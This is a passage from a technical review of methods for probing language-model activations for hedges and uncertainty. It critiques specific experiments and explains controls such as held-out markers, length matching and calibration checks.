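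The last layer can be a poor choice. In a student project, *An Inside Look Into How LLMs Fail to Express Complete Certainty*, Fajardo trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using activations from five layers of Mistral 7B. Average accuracy was 67% at layer 16 and fell steadily to 59% at layer 32, the last. Neither study looked for markers in these tests, so the best layer for detecting a hedge could be different.

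Most researchers therefore try every layer, but the best layer's accuracy can be partly luck. If probes on 32 layers each guessed at random on 100 test pairs, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 60%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still safer to choose the layer on one set of sentences and report its accuracy on another.

### Four ways to measure the difference

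The simplest measure is the *Euclidean distance* between two activations, which is the length of the difference between them. In the invented example from the first section, the ECG activations were (2, 1) and (2, 4), which are 3 apart. The X-ray activations were (4, 1) and (6, 4), which are √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 apart. Distance measures how much an edit changes an activation but not in which direction, so an edit unrelated to certainty could produce the same distance.

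*Principal component analysis* finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, without using labels. If hedged and plain sentences form separate clusters along the first two components, some difference between them is among the largest in the data, but that difference may not be certainty. If no clusters appear, certainty may still have its own direction, along which the activations vary less than they do along the directions for topic or length.

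A difference in means uses the labels. In the invented example it was (1, 3). Multiplying an activation by this direction, number by number, and adding up the results gives its *projection*, which is 5 for the plain ECG sentence and 14 for the hedged one. If adding new hedges to new sentences also raises their projections, the markers have a common effect. Averaging over more pairs doesn't remove a difference that every pair shares, such as an extra word in the hedged sentence.

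Training can help a probe detect a weaker signal by reducing the weight of activation values that vary for other reasons. It can also lead the probe to rely on accidental differences between the two sets of prompts, and a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

### An experiment with 3,114 pairs

In November 2025, Sridhar and colleagues measured distance at the last token in every layer of three small models. They selected sentences containing words such as "must" and "should" from the claims in a collection of persuasive arguments that Anthropic had released. They replaced the word with a blank and offered two options, for example "A) must B) might". Each prompt had two versions, one ending in the letter of the certain option and the other in the letter of the uncertain one.

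They called their measure Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty, or MSU. For layer l and N pairs,

MSU(l) = (1/N) × Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(l, certain) − hᵢ(l, uncertain)‖.

Here hᵢ is the last-token activation for pair i, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. MSU is therefore the average distance between the two activations in a pair.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | MSU averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
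| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.1 billion | 16 | 9.4 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 308 million | 24 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 391 million | 24 | 11.5 |

MSU rose with depth in all three models. In Llama, it went from 2.67 at the first layer (layer 0) to 31.96 at the last (layer 15). The researchers concluded that the models build up a representation of expressed uncertainty gradually and that it peaks in the final layers. They suggested that this might be true of all models that generate text one token at a time.

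They also applied principal component analysis to each layer and found clear clusters of certain and uncertain prompts. In some later layers the two clusters swapped sides, which they took as a possible sign that the model was moving from words to a more abstract representation of uncertainty.

### The letter at the end

The two prompts in a pair differ only in their final letter, A or B. Both prompts contain "must" and "might", but the sentence itself has a blank instead of a marker. The researchers read the activation at the final letter, the only token that differs, so the experiment has the same weakness as reading at the marker, with A and B replacing "must" and "might".

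Panickssery and colleagues used the same format and warned that activations read at the answer letter can always be separated by letter, so they also looked for separation by behaviour. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a study of steering, also notes that the prompts in such a pair differ only in the answer letter, and its printed examples put the positive answer sometimes at A and sometimes at B. All three examples that Sridhar and colleagues print have the certain word at A, and they don't mention changing the order. If the order was always the same, the "certain" prompts are exactly the "A" prompts, and the letter alone could produce the clusters.

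Alternating the order would make the clusters informative, but it would not rescue MSU. Suppose that changing B to A shifts an activation by (10, 0), and that changing the uncertain option to the certain one shifts it by (0, 1):

| Position of the certain option | Certain minus uncertain | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 10.05 |
| B | (−10, 1) | 10.05 |
| Average | (0, 1) | 10.05 |

The letter's effect cancels out of the average difference, which leaves exactly the effect of certainty. It doesn't cancel out of the average distance, because distances are never negative, so the average distance would still be 10 if certainty had no effect.

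The experiment had no control pairs to show how much the letter contributes. These could have used the same sentences with two options of about equal certainty, such as "A) may B) might". If the order of the options was fixed, the results show only that three small models process A and B differently, and that the difference grows in absolute terms with depth. The models might still encode certainty, but this experiment couldn't show it. If the order alternated, separate clusters for certain and uncertain prompts would be some evidence that the models encode certainty, but the rise in MSU would not.

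The arbitrary sign of a principal component is enough to explain why the clusters swap sides. The vectors (1, 3) and (−1, −3) describe the same axis, so when software fits the components separately for each layer, a cluster can appear on the left in one layer and on the right in the next even though nothing in the model has reversed.

### Vectors that grow with depth

Distances can also increase because the activations get longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why. If each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1 to the residual stream, the squared length of the sum averages L. After 16 layers, the sum has a length of about 4. The next layer's output must be about that long to have much effect, so layer outputs tend to grow as well.

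*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers have observed exponential growth in the length of the activations in several models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that this length often increases by several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers.

Suppose two activations at an early layer are 2.5 apart and each have a length of 5, while at a late layer they are 30 apart and each have a length of 60. The distance is 12 times larger at the late layer, but the relative shift (distance divided by length) is one half at both layers. Multiplying every number in both early-layer activations by 12 would have the same effect.

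Llama's MSU also rose about twelvefold over 15 layer-to-layer steps, an average of 18% per step. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured how fast the vectors grow in three other models and found 8% per layer in Gemma-2-2B, 11% in GPT-2 small and 33% in Qwen3-8B-Base. The rise in MSU is within this range, so ordinary growth in vector length could account for all of it. Checking this would require the vector lengths in the models that Sridhar and colleagues used, which they don't report.

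Vector length alone might also produce a peak at the end. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the first and last layers change the length of the vectors a lot and the middle layers change it little. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Sridhar and colleagues call Qwen1.5 the most sensitive of the three because it has the highest average MSU, but it may just have longer vectors.

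### Duty instead of doubt

The abstract describes the data as clinical statements, but the sentences the paper describes and prints are policy claims, such as "Governments and technology companies must do more to protect online privacy and security." Here "must" expresses obligation. Replacing it with "might" turns a demand into a guess about what governments will do, so even a perfect measure would mix certainty with obligation.

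"Must" is also more insistent than "might". *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (2025) tests the hypothesis that models represent assertiveness in separate parts, notably certainty and persuasion. The researchers group texts by their activations, then manipulate the direction for each part. If the hypothesis is right, a direction calculated from "must" and "might" in political arguments could mostly capture persuasion.

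### A corrected measure

Dividing each distance by the average length of the two vectors removes the effect of growth:

r = ‖h₁ − h₂‖ / [(‖h₁‖ + ‖h₂‖)/2].

Subtracting the same quantity for control pairs then allows for the part of the shift that any comparable edit would cause:

excess(l) = average r for marker pairs − average r for control pairs.

With invented figures, the correction can change which layer appears to matter most:

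| Layer | Distance | Vector length | r, marker pairs | r, control pairs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 9 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The raw distance is greatest in the last layer, but the excess is greatest in the middle one.

Subtraction works badly when the control edit has a much larger effect than the marker. In the letter example, certainty shifted the activation by 1 and the letter shifted it by 10, but the total distance was 10.05, so subtracting the letter's effect left only 0.05. It is better to avoid the letter altogether by putting the marker in the sentence and reading the activation at the full stop. The marker pair could then be "is possibly consistent with" and "is certainly consistent with", and the control pair "is here consistent with" and "is again consistent with".

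Vector length is also an imperfect measure. The *Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* describes outlier dimensions, a few positions in the vector with unusually large values, and notes that the activations of unrelated tokens tend to point in a similar direction. This shared component makes every vector longer, which makes every relative shift smaller. Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting the layer's average activation from each vector and dividing each dimension by its usual spread before calculating r.

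The excess does not show the direction in which the activation moves. A positive value would show that changing the marker moves the activation more than changing "here" to "again" does, but "possibly", "perhaps" and "I think" could each move it in a different direction. To show that they have a common effect, the researcher has to calculate a difference in means from some markers and check the projections of other markers onto it.

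### Evidence from propositions and events

Earlier work found that models can represent whether a text determines if a proposition is true. Li and colleagues treated a text as describing a set of possible situations. A proposition is true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. For example, "The key may be in the chest" would leave "the chest contains the key" unknown. In their game texts, though, a proposition was unknown because the player hadn't explored that part of the world, not because the text contained a hedge.

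A linear probe on T5 labelled every proposition about an object, or pair of objects, correctly in 97% of cases, but always guessing the most frequent state got 82%. The probe recovered the complete state of the game in 54% of cases, compared with 2% for guessing and 11% for the best model with random weights.

In the beaker texts, the researchers also replaced the activations for one beaker with those from a text in which that beaker was empty. The models then wrote instructions suited to two empty beakers in 58% (BART) and 75% (T5) of cases, up from at most 20% and 38%. So the models used the information they encoded, at least about the contents of beakers.

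In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a method that would suit markers well. They took sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events from *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of how people distinguish these categories. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible and with "yesterday" inconceivable. They read the activations at the final full stop, which all the sentences share, and calculated a difference-in-means direction for each pair of categories. To choose the layer, they split the sentences into five parts, then repeatedly calculated a direction from four parts and tested it on the remaining one.

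They then tested the directions on three other sets of sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated every pair of categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and better than principal components. The directions also worked on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", where detecting particular words can't help because both sentences contain the same ones. A marker study could run the same test with "The ECG is certainly abnormal and possibly recent" and "The ECG is possibly abnormal and certainly recent", which a probe for doubt about the abnormality would have to tell apart.

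The projections also reflected differences of degree. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible:

| "Someone is about to stay awake for ..." | People who called it possible | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

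These figures are for Gemma-2-9B. Based on them, a stricter test for markers could require the projections of "possibly", "probably" and "certainly" to be in that order.

These results concern how likely an event is, and the sentences contain no markers, so they don't show that the models represent a writer's doubt. "The sun will possibly rise tomorrow" describes a near-certain event in hesitant words, and a model could represent the likelihood well while ignoring the hesitation. Distinguishing a direction for doubt from one for improbable events would require sentences like this one, where the writer's expressed confidence doesn't match the likelihood of the event.

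Fajardo put markers in front of statements, from "I am 0% certain that" to "I am 100% certain that", and read the activation at the end. Classifiers trained on statements without markers then told true from false in only 51–55% of cases, whatever the percentage in the marker. These classifiers were trained to detect truth, not the marker, so the result mostly shows that a classifier trained on one kind of sentence can fail on another.

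Researchers have very little direct evidence about large current models. Sridhar and colleagues tested models with up to 1.1 billion parameters, and Lepori and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion. In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the directions that Lepori and colleagues found worked less well on new sentences and did not reliably beat sentence probability. All three models in the 2025 marker experiment are below that size, so a better-controlled experiment might find little in them even if larger models encode certainty well. Srivarshinee S wrote in the 2026 proposal that no existing benchmark measured sensitivity to markers. Reading activations requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can repeat these tests on openly released models but not on models that companies offer only as a service.

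## Checking that a readout is reliable

Suppose a probe separates hedged sentences from plain ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The model may represent the writer's doubt, or the probe may only be detecting a few hedging words or the length of the prompt. A researcher can rule out the simpler explanations one at a time, starting with checks that need only a different split of the data and then moving to ones that need new datasets and models.

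Nearly all the evidence in this section concerns internal uncertainty, because the probes predict whether the model's own answer is right. Readouts of markers in prompts need the same checks. Sridhar and colleagues compared distances and clusters, so their experiment can't show how well a marker probe would work.

### New sentences, then new markers

The researcher first splits the data by sentence, so no test sentence appears in training, and keeps both members of a minimal pair in the same set. This tests the probe on unfamiliar topics. The probe can still succeed by recognising words such as "possibly" and "certainly", which occur in both sets.

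The next split therefore puts different markers in the training and test sets. The probe could be trained to distinguish "possibly", "perhaps" and "I think" from "certainly", "definitely" and "I know", then tested on "maybe" and "conceivably" against "undoubtedly" and "surely". If accuracy is 99% on new sentences with the training markers but close to 50% on new markers, the probe has learned a list of words. The model may still represent what those words have in common, but this probe hasn't found it. If accuracy on new markers falls in between, it is worth measuring for each marker separately, since a probe might work for adverbs and fail for phrases such as "I think".

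*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used a strict version of this split to study whether models represent how often a letter occurs in a word. The test set contained no word or token from the training set, so a probe that had only memorised words would have scored at chance. Excluding tokens as well as words also matters for markers, because "possibly" and "possible" may share a token.

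A marker study also has fewer independent tests than test sentences. A thousand sentences built from four markers provide only four tests of whether the probe works on a new word, and failure on one marker can lower accuracy from 100% to 75%. Rotating the held-out markers allows every marker to be used as a test. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, because the language model they studied answered each question about real events several times. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole questions instead of single answers, and a marker study could resample whole markers in the same way.

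### Word lists and random labels

A probe should also beat a word-list baseline that counts the hedges in a sentence and subtracts the strengtheners. This baseline is always correct on sentences built from known markers, so the comparison has to use sentences it gets wrong, such as those where "may" gives permission or where a hedge and a strengthener apply to different words. If the probe does no better on these sentences, it is no more useful than a text search.

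A probe with thousands of weights can learn almost any labelling of a few words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. For words that mark certainty or doubt, "possibly" and "certainly" might both get the label X, and "perhaps" and "definitely" the label Y. Certainty doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 99% on real labels and 97% on random ones, its selectivity is 2 points, and memorising words could explain nearly all of its success. If it scored 99% on real labels but only 60% on random ones, its selectivity would be 39 points.

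The highest expected score on a control task's random labels is the share of test markers that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. With two equally common labels and 80% of test markers seen in training, that is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. If the researcher splits the data by marker, every test marker is new and the maximum falls to 50%, so a control task adds little. It is most useful when there are too few markers to hold any out.

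A probe can have low selectivity even if the model encodes certainty. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the model's weights were random, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Activations that identify each word clearly make random labels easy to learn, and the same activations may also encode certainty. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task removes ambiguity, because "love" always gets one label although it can be a noun or a verb. In a marker study, "may" would likewise have one random label for both permission and doubt. This would make the control easier than the real task, and the difference between their scores would be hard to interpret.

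Some studies use a weaker control, in which every example gets its own random label. Sarfati and colleagues ran it on maths problems, along with a version that shuffled the activations, and both scored near chance. These results rule out some errors in the evaluation, but the random-label control doesn't test whether a probe has memorised words, because a word's label changes from one example to the next.

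### Directions built from words

Braun and colleagues built a readout from word lists and tested it against the same lists. They took 61 words for doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "inconclusive", and 348 words for certainty, such as "unquestionably", from two published collections. A separate language model sorted the words into four categories of uncertainty: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The researchers dropped any word that the tokenizer splits into multiple tokens.

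They then looked for a direction in the residual stream for each word. At the last layer this is easy, because the model scores every possible next token by multiplying the activation by a vector for that token. At an earlier layer, the remaining layers will still transform the activation. The *Jacobian*, a table of rates of change, shows how a small change at layer l alters the activations at the last layer, L. It differs from text to text, so the method averages it over many ordinary texts and positions:

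J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ at or after t.

If e is the vector with which the last layer scores a word, the word's direction at layer l is

g = J(l)ᵀ e.

On average, a small step along g raises the model's score for that word. For each category, Braun and colleagues averaged the directions of the doubt words and subtracted the average for the certainty words. This is a difference in means, taken over word directions instead of sentence activations. They then adjusted the four resulting directions to be at right angles to each other.

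To score an answer, they read one activation, at the token that ends the reasoning trace, two thirds of the way through the layers. Its projections onto the four directions form a vector α, which they scale to length 1. The score is

S = A × H, with A = ‖softplus(2α)‖.

H is the average *entropy* of the model's next-token probabilities over the trace, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and rises as the probability spreads. The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) pushes negative values towards zero, so negative alignment with one category can't cancel positive alignment with another. An activation aligned equally with all four categories has an A of 2.63, and one aligned equally against all four has an A of 0.63. If entropy were the same, an answer with the first activation would score about four times as high as one with the second. But scaling α discards the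 size of the projections, so weak and strong signs of doubt can give the same A.

The method needs no labelled answers and no further generation. It also passes the word-list test. Among traces of similar length, counting the doubt words gave an AUROC for wrong answers of 52% to 59% across three models, while A alone gave 66% to 68%. The full score did as well on the 77% of traces from Google's Gemma 4 that contained none of the words as it did on all traces. But the words are rare in reasoning, and a count of more common ones, such as "wait" and "maybe", might be a stronger baseline.

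Another test examined uncertainty in the prompt rather than markers. The researchers wrote 12 minimal pairs for each category, avoiding words that express doubt. In one pair, the handling charge for a shipment was 85 pounds in one version and "never recorded" in the other. For each category, they took the difference in means in Qwen3.5 and ranked tokens by how closely their directions matched it. For ambiguity, "ambiguous" ranked second out of 248,320 tokens, and for incompleteness the closest matches included many words for "cannot", mostly in Chinese. The resemblance was weak, with the highest cosines between 0.09 and 0.12 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones), but random directions reached only 0.06. For three of the four categories, the activation came from the end of the reasoning, so words the model wrote in its trace could have contributed to the resemblance.

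Braun and colleagues also added the directions to Qwen3.5's activations, and the model then hesitated over simple questions. They show this for single prompts at increasing strengths, with one model and one random seed, and don't report how often the model hesitates. The directions plausibly affect behaviour, but these examples aren't enough to tell how reliably.

### Other datasets, phrasings and models

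A probe can pass all the tests described so far and still work only on the dataset it was trained on. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained *P(IK)* probes, which estimate, before a model answers, the probability that it knows the answer. They had eight models answer each question 32 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a logistic probe to predict that share from the last layer's activation at the end of the question. If a model answered a question correctly 47% of the time, the probe's target was 0.47. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar target based on 50 answers. Teplica and colleagues call P(IK) probes among the most effective methods on familiar data but, citing earlier work, weak on unfamiliar data. They report each probe's scores only on the dataset it was trained on.

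Braun and colleagues measured the loss. They trained several kinds of probe on 256 answers from one of four benchmarks, used 256 more to choose the settings, and applied the probes unchanged to the other three. The benchmarks cover knowledge in many subjects (MMLU-Pro), olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) and trivia (TriviaQA). The AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones were:

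| Readout | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, same benchmark | 81.0% | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Linear probe, other benchmarks | 64.9% | 65.9% | 61.6% |
| Difference in means, same benchmark | 77.3% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Difference in means, other benchmarks | 73.1% | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| U-Space score, no training | 73.2% | 74.3% | 65.7% |

When transferred to another benchmark, the linear probe lost about 13 to 16 points, and small neural networks lost 10 to 22. Difference in means started lower but lost only 1 to 4. With 256 training answers and thousands of numbers in each activation, a fitted probe can easily pick up patterns specific to one benchmark, whereas difference in means fits no weights. The U-Space score beat the transferred linear probe on all three models but did worse than the transferred difference in means on Magistral. On the benchmark it was trained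 for, the linear probe beat the U-Space score on every model, so a researcher who has labelled answers for the task would do better to train a probe.

An average over benchmarks can hide how unevenly a probe transfers between them. The linear probe trained on Gemma's SuperGPQA answers scored 84% on the olympiad problems, higher than on its own benchmark, but 49% on trivia. The linear probe trained on Magistral's trivia answers scored 42% on the olympiad problems. A score well below 50% means the probe ranks answers backwards, so whatever it detects accompanies errors in one dataset and right answers in the other. One small network trained on Gemma's trivia answers scored exactly 50.0% on all three other benchmarks, as it would if it gave every answer the same score.

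Sarfati and colleagues found better transfer in mathematics. They trained linear probes on a standard set of problems and tested them on 580 answers to harder competition problems. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 89%, against 75% for a score based on the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For a version trained to state its confidence accurately, the figures were 93% and 87%. The two studies are compatible because moving from school competitions to harder ones keeps the subject and the form of the answer, whereas moving from trivia to mathematics changes both. Tran's probe lost 20 points even on the same dataset after a user argued for a wrong answer. A claim that a probe generalises therefore means little unless it specifies what changed between training and test.

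A researcher could apply the same steps to a probe for hedges, training it on ECG reports and then testing it on X-ray reports, on contracts, and finally on sentences that end with the hedge ("The scan is abnormal, I think"). If the probe works on the X-ray reports but fails on the final set of sentences, its direction may depend on the hedge's position.

A probe trained on one model usually can't be used on another, because the numbers in the two models' activations don't correspond, so researchers have to repeat the whole procedure for each model. Sarfati and colleagues did this with GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, neither of which was specially trained for forecasting. The new probes ranked forecasts better than the models' stated confidence did, by 10 and 9 points of AUROC respectively. But many traces already contained a draft answer or a probability, which a probe could pick up. Without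 those traces, the advantage was 11 points for GLM-4.5-Air and 5.5 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the margin of error for GLM-4.7-Flash included zero.

### Comparing traces of like length

Reasoning models tend to write more when they get a question wrong. In the experiments with the U-Space score, the median trace for a wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median trace for a right one, depending on the benchmark. A score that only tracks length will therefore look like a measure of uncertainty.

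Take ten invented answers with an uncertainty score for each:

| Traces | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Long | 0.75 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| All | the five above | the five above | 20 of 25 | 80% |

Across all ten answers, the score ranks the wrong answer above the right one in 20 of the 25 pairs (80%). But 16 of those 20 pairs match a long wrong answer with a short right one, so ranking by token count would order them the same way. Among answers of similar length, the score does no better than chance.

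Braun and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,000 questions from each of the four benchmarks, with three answers per question and model. They divided the answers into ten groups by length, calculated the AUROC in each group and averaged the results. Trace length alone had an average AUROC of 68.6% over all answers and 52.4% within the groups. TokUR runs the model five more times, four of them with small random changes to its weights. Its AUROC was 69.6% over all answers and 60.2% within the groups. The U-Space score had an AUROC of 71.1% over all answers, and 1.8 points less within the groups.

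That small loss is an average over models that behaved differently:

| Score | Gemma 4, all → like length | Qwen3.5, all → like length | Magistral, all → like length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 70.1% → 52.1% | 67.7% → 52.7% | 67.8% → 52.3% |
| Mean entropy, H | 68.3% → 66.1% | 72.8% → 68.9% | 60.8% → 62.6% |
| Alignment, A | 73.1% → 66.3% | 71.5% → 66.7% | 68.5% → 67.6% |
| U-Space score, A × H | 73.2% → 68.4% | 74.3% → 71.0% | 65.7% → 68.3% |

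When the researchers controlled for trace length, the full score lost 4.8 points on Gemma and 3.3 on Qwen, and gained 2.6 on Magistral. Alignment with the directions, the new part of the method, lost 6.8 points on Gemma, so a fair part of what it measured there was related to length. Before the control, the full score did worse than trace length on Magistral, probably because long traces contain many predictable tokens, which lower the average entropy where errors are common.

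The U-Space score improves modestly on simpler methods. Across all answers, it ranks about 711 of 1,000 right-wrong pairs correctly, compared with about 686 for length alone. Among traces of similar length, it beats the next-best untrained method on each model by 2 to 5 points. The score takes almost no computation, but it still gets roughly three in ten of these similar-length pairs wrong, so it is not accurate enough to decide which individual answers to trust.

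Matching by length can also remove real information. If doubt makes a model check its work, the trace's length partly results from that doubt, and comparing only traces of similar length hides this part of the effect. Changing the length directly avoids the problem. For 24 easy questions, Braun and colleagues fixed Gemma's answer and filled its reasoning with counting ("1, 2, 3, ..."), up to 20,000 tokens. Scores summed over tokens rose with the padding, while scores averaged over tokens fell towards the value for counting. Alignment, which comes from a single token, changed a little and then levelled off.

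For a marker probe, the equivalent is prompt length. If token count alone separates hedged from plain prompts, the researcher can calculate the probe's AUROC among prompts of equal length, or add neutral words such as "here" to the plain prompts and see whether their scores change.

### Scores that mean what they say

A probe with a high AUROC may still not be *calibrated*, which means that among answers to which it gives 70%, about 70% are right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

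ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − mean score in bin b|.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a score of 0.9 and 70% of them are right, while the other 40 have a score of 0.4 and 40% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 lowers it to 0. The answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

A probe can have a low ECE and still be nearly useless. Gemma 2 9B answered 91% of one set of science questions correctly, and the P(IK) probe that Teplica and colleagues trained on it had an ECE of 0.035. But the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the questions the model answered correctly and on those it didn't, was only 58%, where guessing gives 50%. A probe that gave every question a score of 0.91 would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its scores couldn't have been used to tell which answers were more likely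 to be wrong. On trivia, the probe for Llama 2 7B had a similar ECE of 0.034 but a balanced accuracy of 78%, which makes it much more useful.

The forecasting study found the reverse, with nearly equal ranking but different calibration. Its main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a stated probability. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on one layer's activations across the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the forecast would turn out right. On 3,020 forecasts, AUROC was 75.6% for the probe and 75.8% for stated confidence, but the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% came true 70% of the time, and those with a stated probability of 75% came true 44% of the time.

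Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain a well-calibrated confidence that its words distort. But the probe may be better calibrated simply because they trained it on labels for right and wrong answers and left stated confidence unadjusted. The probe and stated confidence have equal AUROCs, meaning they rank forecasts equally well, so lowering the stated figures by a fixed rule, as in the example above, might have closed much of the calibration gap. In their maths experiment, stated confidence adjusted in this way had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143) for the model trained to state its confidence.

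The probe may also measure the question more than the answer. Probes that read only the prompt reached an AUROC of about 76%. The model's accuracy was 86–94% when an article in the prompt contained the right answer, but around 30% when none did. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the prompt contains the answer. That is useful to know about a forecast, but detecting it doesn't require the model to represent its confidence.

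The probe was less well calibrated on new kinds of question. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, although stated confidence had a higher ECE on both (0.089 and 0.178). Independent replication would be valuable because the researchers work for Goodfire, whose AI agents ran the experiments, and Eternis, which made the forecasting model.

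The same study also tested whether its readout responds to changes in the prompt, which is closer to a marker experiment. The researchers removed one news article at a time, or added a misleading one, and compared the shift in a probe's output with the shift in the model's stated probability. Across 1,792 changes, the two shifted in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than 0.05 while the text of the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. In those cases, the probe's output shifted in the same direction as the stated probability 79% of the time. The probe therefore detected effects of the prompt that a reader of the trace would miss. These results don't show that either the probe's output or the stated probability became more accurate.

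When a marker probe gives sentences a score of 0.8, 80% of them should contain a hedge. Whether they do depends on how common hedges are. In a training set of minimal pairs, half the sentences are hedged, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 that a sentence is hedged. If the probe is then applied to reports in which only one sentence in ten is hedged, and otherwise works as before, the odds for the same score fall to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31%.

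## Separating doubt in the prompt, in the model and in its words

A probe can give calibrated scores on new sentences, markers and datasets yet still measure the wrong kind of doubt. Suppose a researcher collects messages from a medical forum and trains a probe to separate the hedged ones from the certain ones. People hedge more about hard cases, and the model is more likely to get those cases wrong and to hedge in its own reply. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting the writer's "may", the difficulty of the case, or the hedge the model is about to write.

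The two versions in a minimal pair describe the same case, so they are equally difficult. Minimal pairs don't show whether the direction that separates "may" from "is" also separates hard cases from easy ones. To find out, the researcher has to vary wording and difficulty in the same experiment.

### Crossing the marker with what the model can answer

The researcher first asks the model each question several times with no marker of doubt or certainty in the prompt, and keeps the questions it nearly always gets right and those it nearly always gets wrong. Each of these questions is then asked once after a hedged sentence and once after one that expresses certainty. The sentence should be unrelated to the question, as in "The museum is possibly open on Mondays. What is the capital of Australia?" A hedge about the answer itself could change whether the model gets it right, and then the prompt's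 wording and the model's accuracy would no longer be independent.

Researchers can change the marker without changing the question, but they need different questions to compare answers a model knows with answers it doesn't. The two groups of questions need similar topics and lengths, or a probe for knowledge may detect the topic instead.

Here are invented scores from two probes that are both supposed to measure uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1:

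| Sentence | Question | Wording probe | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Model can't answer | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Hedged | Model can answer | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Certain | Model can't answer | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Certain | Model can answer | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Most of the forum messages would fall in the top and bottom rows, where both probes look good, but the middle rows distinguish them. Changing the marker from certain to hedged raises the wording probe's score by 0.82 and the knowledge probe's by 0.03, averaged over the questions. Moving from answerable to unanswerable questions raises the wording probe's score by 0.02 and the knowledge probe's by 0.65, averaged over the markers.

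A probe for the model's readiness to hedge would probably respond to both factors, since a model may hedge because the writer did or because it doesn't know the answer. Its scores might be 0.90, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.10 from top to bottom. A probe that only adds up wording and difficulty could give the same four scores. To tell the two probes apart, the researcher can take the prompts in one row and compare those that led to a hedged reply with those that didn't. If the scores are higher before hedged replies, even among questions of equal difficulty, the probe detects something about the coming reply. Telling the model to hedge in half of the prompts would be easier, but it would add words about uncertainty to those prompts, and the probe could detect those words instead.

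The same prompts can be used to test whether a probe trained on one factor also detects the other. The researcher trains a probe to separate hedged from certain sentences, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The probe then ranks the questions among prompts with the same marker. An AUROC near 50% means that what the probe learned about markers doesn't help it find the questions the model can't answer, while a high AUROC suggests a shared direction. Training on the questions and testing on the markers can give a different result.

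### Comparing the directions

The angle between two directions is the simplest comparison. Researchers usually report its cosine,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for these models, two random directions have a cosine between about −0.03 and 0.03 in 95% of cases. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore no accident, although the directions are still 78 degrees apart.

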